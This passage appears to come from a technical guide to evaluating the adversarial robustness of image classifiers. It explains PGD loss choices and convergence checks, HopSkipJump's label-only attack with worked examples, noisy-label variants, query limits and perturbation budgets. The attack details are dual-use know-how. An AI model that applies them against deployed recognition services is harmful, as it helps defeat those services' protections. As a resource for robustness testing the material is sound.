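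∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the gradient is close to zero. The attack can still use a small gradient because it needs only the signs. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so they round a small enough gradient to exactly zero, which has no sign.

Suppose a two-class model has logits of 2 and 0, giving the first class a score of 0.88. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction, but it reduces the wrong class's score to about e⁻²⁰⁰. That is too small for the usual single-precision format, so the computer stores it as 0. PGD then stays at its starting point, and the model appears robust.

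Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost all entries of its gradient were zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. When the attack used cross-entropy, the network's accuracy was 79.67%, barely less than its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits reduced accuracy to 44.50%.

The usual alternative is a margin loss. The version that Carlini and Wagner made popular is often called the CW loss:

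CW = −z_y + (the largest logit among the wrong classes).

The CW loss is the negative of the margin, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong, whereas cross-entropy has no such threshold. The gradient of the CW loss does not fade as confidence grows, although an extreme rescaling of the logits could still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein remove the dependence on scale by dividing the CW loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.

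For logits of (5, 3, 1) with the first class correct, cross-entropy is about 0.14, the CW loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 shrinks cross-entropy to about 0.000000002 and changes the CW loss to −20, but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it does not work for the two-class models common in tabular work.

No loss is best for every network, so running both cross-entropy and the CW loss avoids having to guess. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 30 steps on the CW loss left 46.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 45.8% left by 20 steps on cross-entropy.

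### Checking that the search has converged

Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the success rate against the number of steps for at least a few inputs; the curve should level off. They also suggest doubling the number of steps, which should not raise the success rate. The number of steps needed grows with the budget and shrinks as the step size grows. For ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to converge in fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps.

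A flat loss curve shows only that more steps with the same settings will not help. The curve also flattens when a run is caught in a cycle or has a zero gradient. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on four robust networks. The loss tended to level off below the best value they could reach by other means. After the doubling test, the tester should therefore also change the step size, the loss and the starting point.

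The success rate is better to plot than the average loss. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs on two adversarially trained models and found nearly identical loss curves, with final averages 0.052 apart. It concludes that average loss does not reliably separate models of different robustness. A few inputs with very high loss can raise the average while many others remain just short of being misclassified.

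### What PGD costs

Each step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The cost of a test is therefore at most

inputs × restarts × steps

pairs of passes, plus a forward pass to check the last point of each run. For 10,000 test images, 20 steps without restarts take 200,000 pairs, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. A test with 100 steps and 20 restarts takes 20 million. In adversarial training the cost recurs in every epoch: according to *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, training with N steps of PGD takes N + 1 forward and backward passes for each update of the parameters.

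Most of the steps in a PGD test go to inputs that the attack never breaks. Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve robust networks with a limit of 1,000 steps. PGD needed a median of two or three steps on the images it broke, so stopping at the first success saves nearly all the steps on those images. They also stopped a run as soon as it revisited a point. For one ImageNet network, this cut the total from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million and left the robust accuracy unchanged at 58.15%, because a run in a cycle can never succeed. Stopping at cycles saved over 90% of the steps for seven of the networks but under 2% for two, whose runs rarely entered a cycle.

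*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) likewise argues against giving every input the same number of steps. It also argues that purely random starting points slow the evaluation.

### The experiments of 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples. They used one random start per training example in each epoch, without restarts, because each example would get a new start in the next epoch. The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks. The last two rows show transfer attacks, which are black-box tests where the attacker computes the changes on a separately trained copy of the network and then submits them to the original.

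| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |
| CW loss (40 steps on MNIST, 30 on CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| FGSM, transferred from a copy | 96.8% | 67.0% |
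| PGD, transferred from a copy (strongest run) | 95.7% | 64.2% |

When the MNIST architecture was trained only on clean images, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM, so PGD training made a very large difference. FGSM overstated the PGD-trained MNIST network's accuracy by about 6 points compared with the strongest PGD run. On CIFAR-10, other settings did not lower accuracy much below 45.8%.

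They also tested whether PGD was finding the highest loss or only a local peak. For each of five images from the two test sets, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image fell within a narrow range, with no outliers. The runs ended at multiple peaks, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the changes leading to them were nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

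From this they conjectured that PGD is a universal first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If no such attack finds much higher losses than PGD, a network trained to resist PGD should resist all of them. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. They allowed that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist, but expected first-order attacks to find them only rarely.

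### How the conjecture has held up

The conjecture held up well on the networks that inspired it. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, reduced the published CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.0%, 1.8 percentage points below the 45.8% in the original table.

The claim is not strictly true of loss values, however. Auto-PGD, a variant that shortens its step when progress stalls, also uses only gradients, and it reached a higher loss than any fixed step size on both of Mądry and colleagues' networks. The effect on accuracy was usually small. Across 43 models, Croce and Hein report an average robust accuracy of 54.00% for Auto-PGD and 54.84% for the fixed-step version that was most often the best, both using cross-entropy loss.

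Doldo and colleagues dispute even this advantage and report that fixed-step PGD often beats Auto-PGD. Their evidence is doubtful. For one CIFAR-10 network they give 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under fixed-step PGD, but Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% for the same network with Auto-PGD, using fewer steps and no restarts. Doldo and colleagues probably set up their 2025 Auto-PGD runs badly. The two credible figures, 61.74% and 62.02%, are almost equal. Their comparison of fixed-step PGD with an ensemble that needs much more computation is more useful. On all but one of their ImageNet networks, the accuracy measured by fixed-step PGD was within one point of the ensemble's, but on CIFAR-100 the gap reached seven points.

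Changing the loss had a larger effect than changing the step rule. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the same fixed-step PGD left 54.84% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with the CW loss. For one defence, Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.49% with the DLR loss. Such cases show that a search that fails to raise cross-entropy can miss easy errors, so PGD with one loss cannot substitute for every gradient-based attack. They do not contradict the conjecture as stated, which concerns how high the loss can go.

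Restarts can strengthen the attack even when different starts reach similar losses. The narrow range of losses in the 2017 study suggests that one start is as good as another, but 20 restarts still lowered MNIST accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points in the same paper. If an image is close to being misclassified, a slightly higher loss is enough to cause a misclassification, and only one restart has to find it.

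*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports the effect of many restarts on one CIFAR-10 network. Attacking with 100 steps and no restarts lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%, using up to 100,000 gradients per image. That evaluation used a subset of 1,000 images, with a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so part of the drop may be due to chance. AutoAttack later lowered accuracy to 54.92% on the full test set with far less computation.

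Restarts matter more when a defence has made the loss surface rough. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examined defences that train a network to give similar logits to pairs of inputs. Two of these defences hindered PGD at its default settings without making the network robust. The paper recommends a grid search over PGD's settings with many restarts.

For well-behaved models, a few restarts seem to be enough. Doldo and colleagues found that splitting 500 steps among several starts, instead of using them all on one, lowered accuracy by at most about 0.3 points. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* ranked 20 image encoders almost identically with one restart and with five (rank correlation above 0.97), though a weakness shared by all the runs could still distort the ranking.

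The conjecture also does not cover attacks that do not use gradients. Mądry and colleagues expected attackers without access to the network to do worse, and their transfer attacks did. But on their MNIST model, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 90.57%, while Square Attack reduced it to 88.56% with a random search that uses only the model's output scores. On all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack produced the lowest or joint-lowest accuracy of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

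## HopSkipJump: finding adversarial examples from labels alone

HopSkipJump searches for the closest input that the model labels differently from the original. It has no access to the model's gradient, so it estimates the direction of each step by submitting many inputs close to the decision boundary and recording the label each one gets. This can take thousands of queries for each original input.

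### Boundary Attack and its discarded queries

HopSkipJump builds on Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Boundary Attack starts from an input that has a wrong label, such as an image of random noise, and moves towards the original in a random walk. At each step it tries a random move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small move towards the original. If either move restores the original label, the attack rejects it and tries another.

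The attack adjusts the length of its moves. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of these moves should keep the wrong label. When far fewer do, the attack shortens them. It has converged when only tiny moves towards the original keep the wrong label.

Boundary Attack's results were about as good as those of white-box attacks, but took far more computation. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, its median squared distance was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it used about 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for theirs. Because Boundary Attack never uses the gradient, it also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, where FGSM failed.

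Many of the attack's queries go to rejected moves, which leave it where it was. Even with well-chosen lengths, about half of the sideways moves are rejected. But a rejected move shows that the original class lies in that direction. HopSkipJump uses the labels on both sides of the boundary to estimate which way to go.

### The start and the binary search

Here x is the original input and x̃ is an input that the model labels differently. In an untargeted attack, HopSkipJump finds its first x̃ by mixing x with random noise and increasing the share of noise until the label changes. A targeted attack starts from an image of the target class. Chen and colleagues swap these two starting methods in one passage of their paper, but they state them correctly when describing their experiments.

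Each iteration begins with a binary search for the boundary between x and x̃. For the ℓ2 norm, the search runs along the straight line

p(w) = (1 − w)x + w·x̃.

Here w is the weight on the wrong-label input x̃, so w = 0 gives the original and w = 1 gives x̃. Chen and colleagues call the weight α, but α = 1 gives the original in their projection formula and the wrong-label input in their pseudocode.

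The search starts with the range from 0 to 1 and queries the midpoint. If the label there is wrong, the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the range, and otherwise it becomes the new lower end. The search repeats this step until the range is no wider than a threshold θ, then returns the upper end, which always has a wrong label. (This θ is unrelated to the model's parameters, which HopSkipJump cannot access.) If the label changes several times along the line, the search finds one of the changes, but not necessarily the one closest to x.

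For the ℓ∞ norm, p(w) instead clips every feature of x̃ to within w·‖x̃ − x‖∞ of its value in x. The endpoints and the binary search are unchanged.

For an input with n features, the threshold is

θ = n^(−3/2) for ℓ2 and θ = n^(−2) for ℓ∞.

A search on CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, therefore takes 18 queries under ℓ2 and 24 under ℓ∞. It takes 26 and 35 queries, respectively, on ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels.

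### Estimating a direction from labels

The binary search in iteration t returns a point xₜ just past the boundary, on the wrong-label side. To estimate the direction that leads most directly away from the original class, HopSkipJump draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and queries the points xₜ + δₜuᵢ, where δₜ is the distance from xₜ to each query point.

Let φᵢ be +1 if probe i gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the original one. In a targeted attack, only the target class counts as +1. The simplest estimate of the direction is the average

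(φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B·u_B) / B.

HopSkipJump reverses the direction of each probe that still gets the original label, then averages these with the directions of the probes that get a wrong label. Movements along the boundary tend to cancel out in the average, leaving mostly movement across it.

Because xₜ lies slightly to one side of the boundary, more than half of the probes may get the same label. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the mean label φ̄, which Chen and colleagues call a baseline:

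ĝ = [(φ₁ − φ̄)u₁ + (φ₂ − φ̄)u₂ + … + (φ_B − φ̄)u_B] / (B − 1).

Suppose 80 of 100 probes get a wrong label. If each wrong label scores 1 and each correct label scores −1, the mean is 0.6. Subtracting this mean as a baseline gives each wrong-label probe a weight of 0.4 and each of the other 20 a weight of −1.6. Each probe with the rarer label therefore has a larger weight in magnitude, and the weights add up to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that subtracting the baseline reduces the random error of the estimate when the labels are uneven enough.

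The number of probes grows with each iteration:

Bₜ = B₀√t, with B₀ = 100.

As the attack gets closer to the minimum distance, it needs a more accurate direction to make further progress.

### Choosing the length of the probes

Long probes reach parts of the boundary that may have curved away, so their labels can give a misleading direction. If the probes are too short, they may all fall on the same side, because the binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. Identical labels contain no information about direction. Chen and colleagues choose

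δₜ = ‖x̃ₜ₋₁ − x‖ / n,

where x̃ₜ₋₁ is the wrong-label input at the start of iteration t, and the distance is in the norm under attack.

This choice fits the accuracy of the binary search. If the ℓ2 distance to x̃ₜ₋₁ is 2 on CIFAR-10, the search stops within 2/3,072^(3/2), or about 0.000012, of the boundary along the line. Each probe has length 2/3,072, or about 0.00065. A random direction in n dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any given direction, so the probe moves about 0.00065/√3,072, or 0.000012, perpendicular to the boundary. This is just enough for many probes to reach the other side.

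The exact length seems to matter little for models that always give the same answer. In a test on a CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues used a reference length ten times the one given by the formula above. On average, it gave a more accurate direction than lengths 10 or 100 times larger or smaller. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), whose *PopSkipJump* adapts the attack to noisy labels, increased the length by several orders of magnitude and found little change in the final distances.

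### How rough the estimate is

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the accuracy of the direction. For a nearly flat boundary and labels without noise, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is about

1 / √(1 + (n − 1)/(0.64·B)).

A perfect estimate has a cosine of 1. On CIFAR-10, the formula gives 0.14 with 100 probes, an angle of about 82 degrees, and 0.41 with 1,000 probes. On ImageNet, it gives only 0.02 with 100 probes.

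So the estimate points only slightly towards the right direction, though on CIFAR-10 it is still much better than a random guess, whose cosine with that direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. HopSkipJump makes progress by taking many rough steps and returning to the boundary after each. By the same formula, the number of probes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features, so large images take more queries.

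### The step and the new search

HopSkipJump turns the estimate into a direction v. For ℓ2 it divides ĝ by its length, and for ℓ∞ it takes the sign of each entry, as FGSM does with the gradient. The first step it tries has length

ξₜ = ‖xₜ − x‖ / √t.

If xₜ + ξₜv has the original label, HopSkipJump halves the step and tries again until the label is wrong. The resulting point is x̃ₜ. A new binary search between x and x̃ₜ then gives the next boundary point. The complete updates are

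ℓ2: xₜ₊₁ = (1 − w)x + w(xₜ + ξₜ·ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂)

ℓ∞: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ξₜ·sign(ĝ), with each feature clipped to within c of its value in x.

The binary search sets w in the ℓ2 update and sets c = w·‖x̃ₜ − x‖∞ in the ℓ∞ update. By default, the attack clips every input to the valid range.

Chen and colleagues compared several step rules on a CIFAR-10 network, and dividing the distance by √t worked best. Dividing by t, or not dividing at all, made the attack converge slightly more slowly, and fixed steps of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 did worse. Trying a grid of step sizes at each iteration used extra queries early on but eventually converged about as fast.

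### A worked iteration

Suppose an input has two features, the original is x = (0, 0), and the classifier gives the wrong label wherever x₁ + 2x₂ > 2. A binary search has reached the boundary at (2, 0), which is 2 away from the original. The closest boundary point is (0.4, 0.8), at a distance of 2/√5, or about 0.89.

Four short probes from (2, 0) illustrate the estimate. Those in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) get a wrong label, and those in (−1, 0) and (0, −1) get the original label. The weighted directions add up to (2, 2), so the estimate points along (1, 1), while the true direction is (1, 2). These four probes can't show that the second feature matters twice as much, because each label gives only the probe's side of the boundary, not its distance from it. Many random probes would give a direction close to (1, 2).

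We now assume that the estimate is perfect. The step in iteration 1 has length 2/√1 = 2 and direction (1, 2)/√5, so it leads to about (2.89, 1.79). The classifier mislabels this point, so the step doesn't need halving. The point is about 3.40 from the original, which is farther than before, but it lies in a better direction from the original.

The binary search moves the point back towards (0, 0). Since 2.89 + 2 × 1.79 is about 6.47, the boundary lies at w = 2/6.47, or about 0.31, and the new boundary point is about (0.89, 0.55). One iteration has reduced the distance from 2 to 1.05, and the minimum is 0.89. The next step has length 1.05/√2, or about 0.74, and the binary search after it reduces the distance to 0.94.

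For ℓ∞, the same start and a perfect estimate give a step to (4, 2). Clipping both features to c gives (c, c), which is on the boundary when 3c = 2, so a single iteration reaches the smallest possible distance, 2/3. As with FGSM, the sign step works especially well when the boundary is flat.

### What the theorems prove

Chen and colleagues prove theorems about separate parts of the attack. The two main theorems use a margin function S, which is positive where the label is wrong and zero on the boundary. For an untargeted attack, S is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class.

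Theorem 1 covers the ℓ2 updates for a model with two classes, and assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient of S. It also requires S to be twice differentiable, with a gradient that changes at a limited rate and never gets close to zero on the boundary. If the step is ‖xₜ − x‖·t^(−q) for some q strictly between 1/2 and 1, then

1 − cos(angle between xₜ − x and the gradient) ≤ c·t^(q−1)

for some constant c. The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the line from the original to xₜ becomes perpendicular to the boundary. Such a point is called stationary. The nearest boundary point has this property, as (0.4, 0.8) does in the example, but on a curved boundary other points may have it too. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the minimum distance. The algorithm also uses q = 1/2, which the theorem excludes.

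Theorem 2 concerns the direction estimate at a point exactly on the boundary. It again assumes that the gradient of S changes at a limited rate, with K as the limit. For probes of length δ, the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9K²δ²n² / (8‖∇S‖₂²).

As δ shrinks to zero, the cosine approaches 1, so the direction is unbiased in the limit. The bound also shows why δₜ has a factor of 1/n, which cancels the n² in the error term. However, the theorem limits only the error of the expected estimate, which is an average over infinitely many sets of probes. A single estimate from 100 probes can still point about 82 degrees away from the true direction.

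Neither theorem bounds the final distance after a given number of queries. They also do not cover models without a smooth margin function, such as random forests, although Chen and colleagues show that the attack can work on such a model.

### Where the queries go

Most queries are probes. The first five iterations use 100, 141, 173, 200 and 224 probes, a total of 838. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the binary searches add about 90 queries, and the attack uses at least one more per iteration to check the step. About five iterations therefore fit in 1,000 queries.

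HopSkipJump uses roughly (2/3)·B₀·T^(3/2) probes over T iterations, so doubling the iterations takes almost three times as many queries. About 16 iterations fit in 5,000 queries, 43 in 20,000 and 50 in 25,000. The 50th iteration uses 707 probes.

The probes in one iteration of HopSkipJump do not depend on one another, so a tester can submit them to the model as a batch. In Boundary Attack, each move depends on the label returned for the previous one, so the queries must run in sequence. HopSkipJump therefore needs less running time as well as fewer queries than Boundary Attack.

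### Measured distances

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack and Opt Attack, which searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. They used 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 100 from ImageNet. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and each attack could make at most 25,000 queries per image. The table gives median distances for some of the tests on ResNets.

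| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | Opt Attack | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| | Opt Attack | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
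| | Opt Attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | Opt Attack | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump had the smallest median distance in every comparison of the three attacks, including those not shown here. In the untargeted tests in the table, its lead over the next-best attack was widest at 1,000 queries and narrowed as the budget grew. HopSkipJump's untargeted ℓ2 distance on MNIST after 20,000 queries was 1.48, almost equal to Boundary Attack's 1.50, so its main advantage there was speed. In the targeted ImageNet test, its lead grew from about 12 at 1,000 queries to about 30 at 20,000.

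An ℓ2 distance of 0.56 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a typical change of less than 3/255 per feature. Under ℓ∞, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within the common budget of 8/255 for about 70% of the CIFAR-10 images after 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that success rate.

Targeted attacks on ImageNet are much harder than untargeted ones. The median distance for targeted attacks was 10.95 after 20,000 queries, compared with 9.75 for untargeted attacks after 1,000. A targeted attack has to reach one particular class out of 1,000, and it starts from an unrelated image that may lead it to a poor local minimum. HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

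With enough queries, HopSkipJump can come close to white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner's targeted white-box attack reaches an average ℓ2 distance of 0.33, and that targeted HopSkipJump reaches a comparable distance with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. The comparison is loose because the HopSkipJump figures are medians, which are less sensitive than averages to a few very large distances. On ImageNet, targeted HopSkipJump did not match the targeted white-box attacks within 25,000 queries.

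### Local optima and restarts

A run of HopSkipJump can end at a boundary point that is closer to the original than nearby boundary points but not the closest overall. Brendel and colleagues saw this with Boundary Attack, which converged to two different minima over ten runs on the same image. The two minima were at similar distances from the original, but this is not guaranteed for other images.

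As with PGD, the tester can repeat the attack from several starting points and keep the closest adversarial example for each input. Every distance HopSkipJump finds is an upper bound on the true minimum distance, so the shortest one gives the tightest bound. Restarts use up queries, so a single long run may be better if the distance is still falling.

### Noisy labels

HopSkipJump assumes that the model always gives the same label for the same input. This assumption fails if the model adds random noise to its inputs, switches off random units when it makes predictions, or crops each image at random, as some defences deliberately do.

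The binary search is especially sensitive to noise. If each query has a 5% chance of putting a point on the wrong side of the boundary, a search of 18 queries has only about a 40% chance of containing no errors. An early error sends the search into the wrong half of the line, and the remaining queries cannot correct it. The probes then start too far from the boundary to reveal its direction.

The direction estimate is less sensitive to this kind of noise because it averages over many labels. According to the formulas of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, if labels are wrong 5% of the time, the estimate needs only about 23% more probes for the same accuracy. But some models give increasingly random labels as an input approaches the boundary. The labels for very short probes are then close to coin flips, and the estimate needs far more probes.

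Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST network by replacing a share of its labels at random. The table gives median ℓ2 distances divided by the square root of the number of features. Majority voting means submitting each input three times and taking the most common answer.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump with majority voting | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
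| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Replacing 5% of labels more than tripled HopSkipJump's median distance. A tester unaware of the noise would conclude that the network had become much more robust. Majority voting removed most of the damage at 5% but less of it at 10%, and used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump.

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between x and x̃. It chooses each query to be as informative as possible about the curve's position, steepness and noise level, then updates its estimates of all three. It uses these estimates to calculate how many probes will make the direction as accurate as HopSkipJump's would be without noise. Its probes are also much longer than HopSkipJump's, about 0.55 times the current distance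 on CIFAR-10 instead of 1/3,072 of it.

This kept the final distances almost constant across several kinds of noise, including randomised defences. At low noise, an attack took about as many queries as HopSkipJump, but at high noise it could take a million queries. Before using HopSkipJump, a tester can check for noise by submitting the same inputs several times, especially inputs near the boundary.

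### Query limits and detection

Online services often restrict how many queries a user can submit. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute for Google's image-recognition service in 2019. At that rate, 25,000 queries for one image take about 14 minutes, and the same attack on 1,000 images takes almost ten days. Paid services also charge for each query.

HopSkipJump submits many nearly identical inputs in a short time, so a service can look for this pattern and block the user. A service can also withhold the label when the model is uncertain about an input, for example by returning "unknown". This removes some of the information near the decision boundary that decision-based attacks depend on.

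Protections such as query limits and filters make an attack through the service harder, but they don't change the model's decision boundary. To measure the model's robustness, a developer should therefore run HopSkipJump directly on the model, without these protections. When testing the whole service, the developer should report which protections were active and how many queries the attack used.

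### Decision-based attacks of 2025 and 2026

Several newer attacks find closer adversarial examples than HopSkipJump for the same number of queries. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared them directly on 1,000 ImageNet images in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their attack ARS-OPT searches over directions, as Opt Attack does, but adds momentum. PARS-OPT also uses gradients from surrogate models, which are other networks the attacker can fully access. The suffix -S marks versions that draw their random directions from a smaller space. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for an Inception-v4 network.

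| Attack | Extra help | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| QEBA | Smaller space | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT | Two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

QEBA, an attack from 2020, needs fewer queries than HopSkipJump because it probes only in a smaller space, such as that of smooth, low-frequency patterns. This cut the distance between the adversarial example and the original input after 10,000 queries by more than two thirds. ARS-OPT's larger gains also came from using a smaller space, along with surrogate models. Without these, it was slightly worse than HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries in untargeted attacks and moderately better after 10,000.

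The formula for the accuracy of the direction suggests why. With 100 probes, the expected cosine rises from about 0.015 in the images' full space of 268,203 features to 0.08 in the 9,408-dimensional space used by ARS-OPT-S. The smaller space helps only if it contains a good direction, which is plausible for images because neighbouring pixels tend to be related.

Momentum helped more on the Swin Transformer, the second network that Xu and colleagues tested. After 10,000 untargeted queries, the mean distance was 10.64 for HopSkipJump, 7.21 for ARS-OPT, 7.02 for QEBA and 3.99 for ARS-OPT-S. These distances are not comparable with those that Chen and colleagues report for ImageNet, which are medians and come from a different network.

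PARS-OPT needs surrogate networks trained for a similar task, as well as the target model's labels. Its results also depend on the quality of these surrogates. On the Swin Transformer, PARS-OPT reached 5.01 with one surrogate and 3.23 with two, after 10,000 queries in an untargeted attack.

Other recent attacks work within a fixed ℓ∞ budget and change every feature by the same amount, up or down, so they only have to choose a sign for each feature. This restriction is reasonable because adversarial examples from FGSM and PGD often lie at the corners of the ℓ∞ ball.

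Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed *GuidedRay* for targeted attacks of this kind, where finding a starting direction is difficult. They first tried moving the original image in the direction given by the signs of its differences from an image of the target class. This reached the target class in 39% of cases on CIFAR-10 but only 10% on ImageNet. GuidedRay therefore generates many varied directions from target-class images and tests each with a single query. HopSkipJump doesn't need to find a starting direction because it starts at the target-class image itself, although that image may be far from the original. Yuan and colleagues report that GuidedRay had a higher success rate than five other decision-based attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, at every query budget they tested from 500 to 5,000.

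In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the first direction from the frequency patterns in the original image, which takes no queries. Their attack then flips the signs of whole regions at a time and keeps the changes that bring the boundary closer. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, particularly with few queries, and criticise HopSkipJump and similar methods for using many queries to estimate a direction.

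These success rates apply to fixed ℓ∞ budgets, so they do not show which attack would find the smallest ℓ2 change. The results of Xu and colleagues are more relevant to ℓ2 distances. The newer attacks are worth trying when a tester has a fixed ℓ∞ budget and only a few hundred queries per image.

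## Testing image classifiers and recognising false robustness

Images suit norm-bounded tests better than most data, because every feature has the same scale and small changes to many pixels can be nearly invisible. But a fragile image classifier can still look robust if the tester applies the perturbation budget on the wrong scale, or if the model's gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples.

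### Distance as a stand-in for appearance

No formula defines which images look the same to a person, so testers use a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball around each image. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits the change in each colour value to about 3% of its range. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) treat two images as visually identical if the distance between them is small in either norm.

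*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the following budgets for its main results, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | – |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3 |

An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 changes each feature of a CIFAR-10 image by only 2.3/255 if spread evenly, but it also lets an attacker change a single feature by half its range. Papers also define ℓ2 distance differently. Athalye and colleagues normalise theirs by the number of pixels, so their ImageNet budget of 0.005 is not comparable with the 3 in the table.

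Many changes that a person would hardly notice lie outside these balls. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change a pixel beside a sharp edge from black to white, the largest possible ℓ∞ change. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 25.5/255, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

Robustness inside the ball may not carry over to such changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard and collection of robust models, includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average over many kinds of image corruption. But it shows that accuracy at 8/255 measures robustness to only some of the changes that leave an object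 recognisable.

### One budget on three scales

Many image networks normalise their input before the first layer by subtracting a mean μ from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation σ. A pixel change of δ then becomes δ/σ, so the budget must also be divided by σ. The table converts 8/255 using the usual ImageNet standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue.

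| Input scale | Equivalent of 8/255 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0314 |
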